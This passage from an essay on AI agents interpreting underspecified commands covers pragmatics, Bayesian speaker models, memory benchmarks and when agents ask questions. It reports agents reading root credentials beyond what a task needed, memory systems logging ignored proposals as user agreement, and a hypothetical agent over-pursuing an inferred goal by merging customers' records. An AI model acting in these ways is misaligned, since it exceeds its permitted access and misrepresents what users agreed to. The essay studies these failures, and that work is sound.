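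Users who signalled one misunderstanding were also more likely to signal another. In WildChat, users signalled a misunderstanding at 12 per cent of their first opportunities to do so, but at 30 per cent of opportunities when they had also signalled one at the previous opportunity. Misunderstandings may cause further misunderstandings, but some requests are also harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.

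Zeng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 89 pairs. A director described twelve pictures of baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from a set of sixteen and arrange them in that order. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to invent names for them. Each pair did the task four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off to keep its replies quick.

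Human pairs started at about 80 per cent accuracy and finished above 90, using fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket that had taken them several attempts to describe. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about fifteen percentage points a round. When a human directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest and did not improve, though these pairs used the most words. The model often repeated the whole description when a human would have typed "got it".

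This is good evidence that human pairs built up a shared shorthand and pairs with GPT-5.2 did not, but it is weaker evidence about why accuracy fell. In later rounds, the model sometimes lost track of the task and began describing baskets in the wrong order, which would have confused any partner. In follow-up runs with two copies of GPT-5.2 and some reasoning switched on, accuracy mostly stayed above 90 per cent. Because accuracy did not rise steadily, Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning produced no common ground either. But they ran each setting at most twice, and a pair that starts with eleven baskets out of twelve correct has little room to improve. The AI pairs' descriptions also stayed long, which is a better sign that they lacked common ground.

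### What a longer instruction can and cannot add

People need unstated background to obey commands like Searle's "cut the grass" and "cut the cake." Searle thinks this background consists mostly of abilities and know-how, and only partly of things that anyone could write down. For example, people reach for a knife to cut a cake without first consulting a belief about lawnmowers. The background therefore goes beyond common ground in Stalnaker's sense, which consists of information.

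Suppose the speaker is more specific and writes, "Delete the exact duplicates, keep the newest copy of each, and leave everything else alone." This excludes I and F but raises new questions. The newest copy could be the one created last or the one edited last. "Everything else" could include the table that logs deletions.

Longer instructions still help, because the new questions they raise matter less than the choice between D and I, and most competent agents would answer many of them the same way. A command that lists 400 record numbers leaves almost no doubt about which records to remove, though it still assumes that the agent is connected to the right database. Since nobody can write everything down, speakers should focus on the information their particular agent is likely to lack. It probably knows what a duplicate is, but it can't know what the manager and the assistant agreed yesterday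 unless someone tells it.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe a prompt to a language model as both an utterance and a substitute for shared context. The user has to supply that context alone and in advance, whereas two people would adjust to each other as they talked. Longer prompts can also contain conflicting cues. In their example, a user asks for a formal email to a boss but wants it casual because the two are close friends. The model may follow whichever cue was more common in its training.

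They also suggest that models lack the practical background that Searle described. That seems too pessimistic about cutting cakes and lawns. People have written a great deal about both, and a model trained on this writing will rarely suggest cutting a cake with a lawnmower. A model's lack of knowledge about local habits is a more serious gap, because an office may never have written them down.

### Forgetting too much or merging too much

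Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) list eleven things a conversational AI system should be able to do. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the database.

| The system should | For example, the agent should |
|---|---|
| Interpret context-sensitive words | Work out which accounts "these" now refers to |
| Manage common ground | Keep this speaker's agreements apart from another speaker's |
| Update the conversational score | Register that the speaker has withdrawn an order |
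| Follow topics and questions | Notice when the talk moves from mailing to billing |
| Accommodate corrections | Accept "I meant the copies" without needing the whole order again |
| Draw pragmatic inferences | See that "clean up" doesn't mean "empty" |
| Reconcile ethics with good communication | Protect privacy without refusing to open any customer's record |
| Cope with merged contexts | Find out whose rules apply when two teams share a chat |
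| Signal breakdowns | Point out that "last month's backup" fits three files |
| Be open about its view of the context | Tell the speaker what it takes the goal to be |
| Remember earlier conversations | Apply last month's standing orders |

They mainly argue that two of these aims conflict. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest text drops out, and the model may recommend a repair that contradicts its earlier advice. Developers can have the model summarise the conversation, enlarge the window, or store notes elsewhere and retrieve them. But summaries lose detail, larger windows cost more and don't help the model identify what matters, and retrieval can miss the right notes.

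Keeping more text also creates the opposite problem, context collapse. The term comes from research on broadcasting and social media, which can merge audiences that used to be separate. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television brought the same speeches to both. Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that something similar happens to a model that receives its whole history as one string of text. A user who asked about a software bug and now asks about a bill may get troubleshooting steps in reply. Sterken and Kirkpatrick are inclined to think such limits cannot in principle be overcome, though they allow that they may be wrong.

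Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this argument well in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, because they gave agents either the full history or one of several memory systems. Their benchmark has 160 scenarios, set in invented histories of 18 sessions over several months. In each scenario, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in another. When a sales pitch later arrives, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

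With the full history available, Qwen3.8-Flash got both right in 14 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-Flash in 7 per cent. The best combination of any model and memory system reached 23 per cent. Forgetting can't explain the errors made with the full history, and in 71 per cent of them the agent had the evidence it needed and still chose wrongly. Agents were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an action if the assistant had proposed it and been ignored than if the assistant had never proposed it.

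In the database example, this could turn D into I. Suppose the agent once asked "Shall I remove inactive accounts whenever I clean up?" and the speaker changed the subject. A memory system may save this as the speaker's preference. Chen and colleagues studied two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that of the ignored proposals kept in memory, between 86 and 100 per cent were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. If that happens here, then when the speaker next says "Clean up the customer database", the agent will have a false record of agreement that supports deleting 1,500 accounts.

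These results support the worry about merging more than the worry about forgetting, but they don't support the claim that the limits are insurmountable. When Chen and colleagues told DeepSeek-Flash which proposals the user had accepted and let it reason before acting, its score rose to 73 per cent. They also built an add-on that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks important actions against this ledger. With the full history, the add-on raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 6 to 56 per cent and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 13 to 49 per cent, without changing either model. Both models still made many errors, but they are small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better with or without a ledger.

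Agreement is also less clear in real conversations than in the benchmark. In WildChat, users ignored 24 per cent of assistants' proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they had agreed. Agents tended to treat ignored and implicitly accepted proposals alike. A ledger that required an explicit yes would avoid false agreements, but agents would then ask again about many things that users thought they had settled.

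### Whether alignment requires language

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues more broadly that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, meaning for AI systems to share people's aims reliably in complex settings. The argument begins with the principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). In the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that controls even an agent with opposed interests. And an agent with exactly the principal's interests can still fail for lack of information. For example, if the principal picks a number and both get paid only if the agent guesses it, the agent will probably guess wrong even though their interests coincide. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly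 a problem of transferring information, and that transferring complex information requires language, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

The number game applies well to the database example. An agent that wants exactly what the speaker wants may still carry out I because it doesn't know that the speaker meant D. LaCroix also doubts that watching the speaker's behaviour could replace talking, since the same behaviour is consistent with many different aims, just as the fifty deletions were consistent with two meanings of "stale".

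One objection is that the argument shows only that language is very useful, not that it is necessary. A speaker can convey D without a sentence by ticking records on a list or rejecting a preview of the result. LaCroix could reply that ticking boxes works only for simple aims, and that nobody could convey a policy on legal holds that way. This is plausible, but the claim then depends on how complex an aim must be before alignment counts as robust. LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is easier to accept.

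In the memory experiments, agents with the full history had a plain-English record of what the user had accepted, but they usually still failed to act on it correctly. This counts against treating alignment as mainly a problem of missing information, though it doesn't refute LaCroix's main claim, since LaCroix says explicitly that language isn't sufficient for alignment. LaCroix would probably answer that the models never received the information in the relevant sense, because he holds that they don't understand language at all and that their outputs are literally meaningless. But LaCroix also allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough for some forms of alignment. If so, the way to test for that grasp is to check whether an agent treats an accepted proposal differently from an ignored one.

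## Inferring the intended reading

An agent that shares little common ground with the speaker can still make an informed guess. It can consider what people usually mean by "clean up", what a customer database is for and what the speaker was just doing, then act on the reading it finds most likely. Human assistants do this routinely, mostly without noticing.

People seldom spell out everything they want, and they don't expect to have to. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example "Delete old documents to free up space". The user assumes the agent will keep active projects and any file without a backup, and may not think to say so. An agent that can infer these exceptions saves the user from listing them, and can keep working when nobody is available to answer a question.

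Agents that take requests literally do worse than agents that infer intent. *AURA* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions that left the user's need unstated, such as "Where is X?" from someone who wants to know whether X is free. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how well they met that need. Literal answers averaged 0.22, an ordinary tool-using agent 0.73, and an agent with an added step for inferring intent 0.80. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, also found that people rated a model's replies as more relevant and of higher quality when its prompt drew attention to what the user was implying.

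Inference is also hard to avoid. An agent that prefers to ask still has to infer which readings are plausible before it can ask a useful question, and then it has to interpret the answer. So the dispute is mainly about how much an agent should do based on an inference.

### The rational speech act model

Grice described how hearers reason about speakers, but he gave no way to calculate how strongly the reasoning supports a conclusion. The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, uses probabilities to calculate this. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model in three steps.

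The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows which readings fit the words but doesn't think about why the speaker chose them. For a reading r and an utterance u,

L₀(r | u) ∝ P(r) × fit(u, r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability of the reading before anyone has spoken. The value of fit(u, r) is 1 if the words can express the reading and 0 if they can't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we rescale the results to add up to 1.

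Next comes a speaker who wants this listener to arrive at the right reading, but who would rather not say more than necessary:

S(u | r) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(r | u) − C(u)])

The first term in the brackets measures how informative the words are, and C(u) is the effort of saying them. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best words available.

Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to the readings that would have led such a speaker to choose them:

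L₁(r | u) ∝ P(r) × S(u | r)

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker refers to one of them by saying "blue". The literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. If all the words take equal effort and α is 1, that speaker would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no single word that fits only that object, and would say "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square 0.6 and the circle 0.4, which is the kind of inference Grice described. A listener whose prior for the circle was above 0.6 would still consider the circle more likely.

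### What the words "clean up" add

Suppose experience with similar companies suggests priors of 0.5 for D, 0.2 for I and 0.3 for F. The speaker can say "clean up", which fits all three, or an exact command that fits only one, such as "delete the exact duplicates". When α is 1, the speaker's formula reduces to L₀(r | u) multiplied by an effort weight, which is smaller for longer commands. Let this weight be 1 for "clean up", 0.5 for the exact commands for D and F, and 0.25 for the longer exact command for I.

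A literal listener who hears "clean up" keeps the prior probability of each reading, while an exact command raises the probability of the reading it specifies to 1. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) also builds the priors into the literal listener in its version of the model.

| Reading | Prior | Weight of the exact command | Chance that the speaker says "clean up" | Posterior |
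|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50 | 0.55 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.44 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375 | 0.25 |

The posterior is the probability of each reading once the agent has heard the command. To get it, we multiply the prior by the chance in the fourth column and rescale. The command raises the probability of D from 0.50 to 0.55 and barely changes that of I, so nearly all of the agent's confidence in D came from the prior. If 100 such speakers gave this command and the agent carried out D every time, about 45 of them would get something they didn't mean.

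The result also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Scontras and colleagues usually start the literal listener from equal probabilities instead of the priors. This lowers D to 0.46 and raises I to 0.26, because a speaker who means I saves the most effort by being vague. If we keep the priors but assume a more careful speaker, with α at 4, D rises to 0.73. Both versions are reasonable, but they lead to quite different levels of confidence in D.

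The basic model also leaves out the stakes. A speaker who wants to lose 1,500 accounts has a good reason to say so, even if that makes the command longer. If only one in ten such speakers would say just "clean up", the posterior for I drops from 0.20 to 0.05, so this assumption matters more than everything else the agent learned from the words.

So far the speaker has had a definite reading in mind. Suppose we add a fourth possibility, that the speaker hasn't decided, with a prior of 0.2, and shrink the other priors to make room. An undecided speaker will always say "clean up", because no exact command fits. Hearing "clean up" therefore raises the probability that the speaker is undecided from 0.20 to 0.39, above D at 0.34. With these numbers, a vague command is better evidence that the speaker is undecided than that they have any particular reading in mind.

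### Inverse planning

People also reveal what they want through their actions. If someone says "Can you hold that door?", the listener looks at which door they are walking towards. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* to introduce an assistant that combines evidence from a person's words and actions.

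Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would explain them. For each goal the person might have, the assistant computes a joint plan for the two of them. It assumes that the person usually takes efficient steps, so that an action's probability falls as the cost of reaching the goal by that route rises. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say what the person said. In simplified form,

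P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 puzzles in which a player has to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The player makes a few moves and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. They also tested it on 25 simulated household tasks. In one, the person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each. One hundred people judged some of the gem puzzles for comparison.

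| Who or what inferred the goal | Probability given to the true goal, gem puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant using actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Assistant using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Assistant using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested |

The combination did much better than either source alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the assistant update only on the person's actions, not its own. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far and treats this as part of the joint plan would conclude that the person has a goal that needs no help. Similarly, an agent that has never touched the inactive accounts shouldn't take that as a sign that the speaker wants to keep them.

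Suppose the speaker merged three pairs of duplicate records by hand just before saying "Clean up the customer database". If people who mean D or I are ten times as likely to do this as people who mean F, the probabilities become 0.71 for D, 0.25 for I and 0.03 for F. The agent can now be fairly confident that the job involves duplicates. But reading I, which would destroy 1,500 accounts, involves duplicates too, so it has also become more probable.

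### Pragmatic habits learned from text

Language models can pick up a hint without running any of these formulas. They learn to predict text, and much of it shows people responding to hints, polite refusals and half-finished requests. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) cites earlier findings that models understand implied meanings better after instruction training, and that training on preferences between answers helps more than training on good examples alone.

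*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game to compare this learned ability with explicit calculation. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a clue such as "early winter". The other player guesses the number. The study used 100 problems and collected 40 human guesses for each. Without any step-by-step reasoning, the largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and adding the rational speech act calculation did not significantly improve their accuracy.

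The calculation did help models give clues. When people guessed from clues written by the model Qwen3 32B, their average error was 15.5 points. The error fell to 11.9 when the model first worked out how a listener would interpret each candidate clue, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. So a model can understand hints well without reasoning explicitly about the speaker, though explicit reasoning still helps with some tasks.

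### How well models infer what people mean

Models that do well at a game with one-line clues may not do as well in ordinary conversation. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin Chinese, covering matters such as irony, indirect requests and metaphor. Some items came from purpose-written stories and others from dialogue, including television scripts. In English, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97 per cent on the purpose-written items and 86 per cent on the dialogue, while the average for all eight models fell from 74 to 55 per cent. The two sets test partly different skills, but scores also fell on the three skills they share. The models' mistakes on the dialogue were also more likely than people's to be literal readings.

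*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also drop an implicature when the speaker cancels it. For example, when Bo offers to help, Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which suggests that Bo should buy them. Aya can then cancel this suggestion by adding that Cai must have got round to it by now. The test has 271 such items, some invented and some from recorded telephone conversations or newspapers. A model passed an item if it accepted the implicature at first and then became less confident of it.

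| Task | Invented conversations: people | Invented conversations: best model | Recorded conversations: people | Recorded conversations: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the implicature | 91% | 81% | 78% | 60% |
| Recognise it and then revise | 90% | 76% | 72% | 40% |

Two models also scored perfectly on sentences with "some", which usually implicates "not all", when the researchers hid the sentence and the conversation from them, so they were relying entirely on their priors. That isn't a mistake in itself, since the agent in the database example also got most of its confidence from priors, but it becomes one if the model doesn't change its mind when the speaker says something unusual. On the recorded conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly kept its opinion after an irrelevant remark 96 per cent of the time, but moved in the right direction after a cancelling remark only 32 per cent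 of the time. The second figure may be somewhat too low, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten true-or-false answers, which is too few to detect a small change.

In both studies, the models had all the information they needed. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested cooperation when each party knows something the others don't. Three models acting as directors each saw one side of a block structure. A fourth model, the builder, had to construct it from their instructions within 20 turns. Most games started with part of the structure already in place.

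A single builder that could see all three sides finished about 92 per cent of the structure, a gain of about 62 percentage points from the start. When directors had to pass on instructions, the gain fell to between 10 and 16 points, even though everyone could still see everything. When the views were private, it fell to about 6 to 8 points. So most of the loss came from having to communicate, and keeping the views private added to it.

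VanderHoeven and colleagues then told the builder to consider whether each instruction was accurate, relevant, clear and sufficiently informative. When the directors were GPT-4.1-mini, the gain rose from 5.8 to 8.7 points, an increase on the edge of statistical significance. When they were the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the prompt made no detectable difference. Giving the builder a tool that previewed the effects of each instruction usually helped more. But the tool estimated progress towards a structure the builder couldn't see, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than better interpretation.

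Better listeners also coped with some faults in instructions more easily than with others. The stronger builder was less troubled by long-winded instructions. When directors described their side inaccurately, it made more legal moves than the weaker builder, but those moves were no more likely to be correct. An agent that is good at interpreting commands can therefore find a way to act on a command that is wrong. If a speaker tells it to delete last month's backup but means this month's, good interpretation won't reveal the mistake.

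Prompting with theory works better on tests of single remarks. Sato and colleagues gave models a summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory before 520 questions about implied meaning. The summary of Grice raised accuracy in every model tested, by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. Summaries of invented theories and instructions to think in terms of graph theory did less well, which suggests that the content of the theory helped. The evidence is weaker for prompts that only named a theory, which often did no better than one naming an invented theory, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics".

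None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. A more lasting limitation is that most of the questions give the model a short list of interpretations that includes the right one, whereas an agent with a database has to think of the interpretations itself.

### A probable reading with a terrible downside

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the speaker means I, and thinks the only alternative is D. If it carries out I and the speaker meant D, the company loses 1,500 accounts it wanted. If it carries out D and the speaker meant I, the speaker has to send another command. An agent that acts on the most probable reading ignores this difference.

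Defenders of inference can reply that a sensible agent considers the less probable readings as well as the most probable one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible. In one puzzle, the player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want.

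We can apply the same rule to the database. Suppose wrongly deleting the inactive accounts is a loss of 100 and wrongly leaving them is a loss of 2. Carrying out I then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and carrying out D has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent should choose D, even though it thinks the speaker probably meant I. It should carry out I only if it is more than 98 per cent sure.

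This is a good reply, but it requires the agent to know how serious a mistake would be. In the puzzles, a mistake wastes a few moves. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests are closer to the database example, because 56 of their 205 scenarios involve irreversible harm that the user never mentions. Agents could discover the danger by looking around, for example by checking whether a file had a backup. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on these scenarios, 50 per cent, and GPT-5.2-pro had the best score on the whole set, 48 per cent.

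Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail on everyday commands. The reasons for failure are more informative. Agents often acted on what they could see at the start without checking anything else. An agent that hasn't looked for a backup will underestimate the harm of deletion, and applying the expected-cost rule will then lead it to the wrong action, even though the calculation looks precise.

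### Priors about somebody else

A prior of 0.5 for D might be right for companies in general but wrong for this one. Suppose the speaker is a privacy officer responsible for deleting data the company no longer needs. For people in that job, suitable priors might be 0.2 for D, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for F. The same calculation gives I a posterior of 0.79. An agent that uses the general priors will carry out D and leave the records the officer most wanted deleted. It will mainly misinterpret speakers whose jobs or habits are unusual.

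Language models may make this worse by giving too much weight to the typical answer. In the party game, people's guesses varied a good deal, while the models' guesses clustered tightly even when their averages matched the human ones. A model can therefore predict the average person's answer accurately and still underestimate how much people differ.

The obvious remedy is to learn about the speaker. The agent might need only a job title to recognize that I is a serious possibility, and past commands would help more. But personal histories can be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that memory systems often record a proposal the user ignored as something the user wanted. Even an accurate history is little help with a case unlike any in it, such as the first account under legal hold. A personal prior is usually better than a general one, provided the agent doesn't mistake a few similar cases for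 thorough knowledge of the person.

### Pursuing an inferred goal too far

An agent might infer the speaker's goal almost perfectly and still do something the speaker would hate. Suppose it correctly infers that customers should stop getting two catalogues, and tries to minimize double mailings. After it deletes the 400 exact duplicates, 90 homes still get two catalogues. Some of these homes have one customer listed under two spellings, and others have a mother and daughter with the same name. Merging every pair of records stops the double mailings, but the company loses some of its customers' records.

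The inferred goal was good enough to choose between D and F, because D served the goal and was also what the speaker preferred. But it was a poor target for further effort, because an agent that searches hard for ways to reduce double mailings will eventually find some that the speaker would not want. A more capable agent understands the speaker better, but it also finds more of these unwanted methods.

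An agent can only compare goals it has thought of, so calculating probabilities doesn't remove the problem. The gem puzzles had four possible goals, and the right one was always among them. If the agent's list contains "fewer double mailings" but not "fewer double mailings without merging different people", no amount of evidence will lead it to the second.

One reply is that understanding a command includes understanding that the speaker doesn't want it taken to extremes. This is true of most commands, and a model that has read widely will know, for example, that nobody wants families merged to save on postage. The reply is less reassuring for methods that nobody has written about, which a capable agent may be the first to find.

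Another reply is to let the agent use the inferred goal only to choose among readings that the words allow. An agent told to "delete the exact duplicates" would then leave the mother's and daughter's records alone, however many catalogues they got. But the restriction can make an agent less helpful. In one of the gem puzzles, the player asks for a single red key but needs two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant fetches both, whereas an agent that kept to the words would fetch one. The restriction also gives the least protection when the command is vaguest, since merging the two records might count as cleaning up the customer database.

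## Asking before acting

An agent that can't tell whether the speaker meant D, I or F can ask: "Should I delete the 400 exact duplicates, delete the inactive accounts as well, or only correct the formatting?" The speaker can answer in a few seconds, whereas restoring 1,500 deleted accounts might take days or be impossible.

Asking helps both when the agent lacks evidence of what the speaker meant and when the speaker hasn't decided. If the speaker hasn't decided, the question may influence the answer. Either way, the decision stays with the person who has authority over the database.

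But questions take up the speaker's time. A speaker who has to answer forty of them about phone numbers and date formats might as well clean up the database alone. So the agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the answer reduces the expected loss by more than the question costs. In symbols, the value of a question is

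V = minₐ E[L(a, r)] − E_y[minₐ E[L(a, r) | y]] − c

L(a, r) is the loss if the agent does a when the speaker meant r, y is the speaker's answer, and c is the loss from asking itself. The first term is the expected loss of the best act available now. The second is the expected loss of the best act once the agent has the answer, averaged over the answers the speaker might give.

The rational speech act calculation gave probabilities of 0.55 for D, 0.20 for I and 0.25 for F. Suppose the losses are as follows, in arbitrary units.

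| What the agent does | Loss if the speaker meant D | Loss if the speaker meant I | Loss if the speaker meant F | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.50 |
| I | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80.00 |
| F | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4.35 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should do D, which has an expected loss of 3.5. If it asks and the speaker names the right reading, the expected loss falls to zero. If asking itself adds a loss of 2, the net value of asking is 3.5 − 0 − 2 = 1.5, so the agent should ask.

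A narrower question may not be worth asking. An answer has value only if it might change what the agent does, and if the speaker answers no to "Do you want the inactive accounts deleted?", the agent still does D, as it had already planned, and still runs the risk that the speaker meant F. That question sounds the most urgent because I is the most destructive reading, but the answer lowers the expected loss only from 3.5 to 2.5, a reduction smaller than the loss from asking. "Do you want anything deleted at all?" lowers it from 3.5 to 1, so that question is worth asking.

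The agent's confidence is also a poor guide on its own. Suppose it is 97 per cent sure that the speaker meant I and thinks the only alternative is D. Doing I then has an expected loss of 3 and doing D an expected loss of 4.85, so a question with a loss of 2 is worth asking. Suppose instead that it is 85 per cent sure of D and the only alternative is F. Doing D then has an expected loss of 1.5, so the same question isn't worth asking. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 90 per cent would get both cases wrong.

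*LHAW* states the same principle for long tasks and lists three drawbacks of asking: a question interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. It studies the benefits and drawbacks separately rather than in one calculation. Any such calculation would cover only the risks the agent has noticed. An agent that hasn't seen that thirty of the duplicates have orders attached has no reason to ask about them.

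### What agents do when a command leaves something out

*AM-Bench*, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how agents behave when parts of a command are unclear or missing. It has 48 practical tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or reporting on a website's access logs. Each task has a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are unclear or missing. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

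| Version of the task | Completed the task | Kept within the constraints | Did both | Asked the user something | Estimated gain in success if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
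| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Most agents could not finish the task when its goal was unclear or missing. Some of these agents deserve credit, because no user replied to questions, so an agent that asked which permissions to set and then waited was counted as not finishing. But many agents stopped without asking. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent stayed within the constraints but did not finish in 112 of the runs with a missing goal, and in 57 of those it had asked nothing.

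When the context was unclear, agents tended to search instead of asking. They processed an average of about 181,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, compared with 107,000 for the full version. Only 28 per cent of the runs with unclear context succeeded.

When constraints were missing instead, agents finished the task as often as they did with the full version, but they nearly always broke a limit that the full version had stated. Nothing blocked their progress, so they had no obvious reason to ask, and they asked in only 4.9 per cent of runs.

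The last column of the table is an estimate. For each run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start, which is optimistic for a single question. Even so, the gain for missing constraints is only about three points, because agents rarely asked. In the few runs where they did, the substitution raised success from 0 to 65 per cent.

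The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked something in 47 per cent of runs in the NullClaw harness but in only 3 per cent in the OpenClaw harness. So when an agent never asks questions, the cause may be the harness as much as the model.

### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

Huang and colleagues judge every version of a task by the limits in the full version, including limits that the agent couldn't read. The low compliance rate of 4.7 per cent is therefore a good measure of what the speaker ends up with, but a poor measure of how much the agents are to blame, because nobody had told them the rules they broke.

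That doesn't excuse everything the agents did. In one task, creating a storage bucket, all three runs without stated limits read a file of root credentials, which give complete control of an account. The matching runs with stated limits finished the task without reading it. A human contractor wouldn't need a written rule to leave such a file closed. The speaker could object to this as fairly as to teaching the children to gamble, even if the speaker had never thought about the file.

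Other rules are impossible to guess. Suppose a company has banned its staff from using one of two similar reporting tools while auditors examine it. An agent that picks the banned tool breaks the rule, but any newcomer could do the same. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same command and access would have suspected a limit. By that test, the agents that read the root credentials were at fault, but the agent that picked the banned tool was not.

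Asking can't help much with limits of the second kind, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect. The speaker is better placed to prevent these mistakes. Agents that could read the limits stayed within them 98.7 per cent of the time, and Huang and colleagues advise users with little time to state the limits first, then the result they want, then the background.

### How much an answer recovers

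In other experiments, agents that asked got an answer. *LHAW* removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing collections, producing 285 incomplete tasks. It compared agents that could ask a user questions with agents that couldn't. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing information. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

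| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Using software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Using software tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Repairing code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Repairing code | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

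Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the tool-use tasks when it had complete instructions. Its score fell 53 points when information was missing, and answers to its questions recovered 31 of those points. On a third collection, of office tasks, no model gained more than about seven points from the answers. These figures don't measure how often everyday commands go wrong, because *LHAW* deliberately included many tasks that agents always failed without the missing information.

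Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than any other model on code repairs with incomplete instructions when there was no user to ask, and it did no better when there was one. It may have found what it needed in the code. An agent should usually look up what it can before asking, since reading a file requires nothing from the speaker.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested code repair in more detail. They took 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full report, from the vague one, or from the vague one with a simulated user who had read the full report. When agents with the vague reports were instructed to ask the user questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89 per cent of its success rate with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54 per cent. The models almost never asked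 unless explicitly encouraged to.

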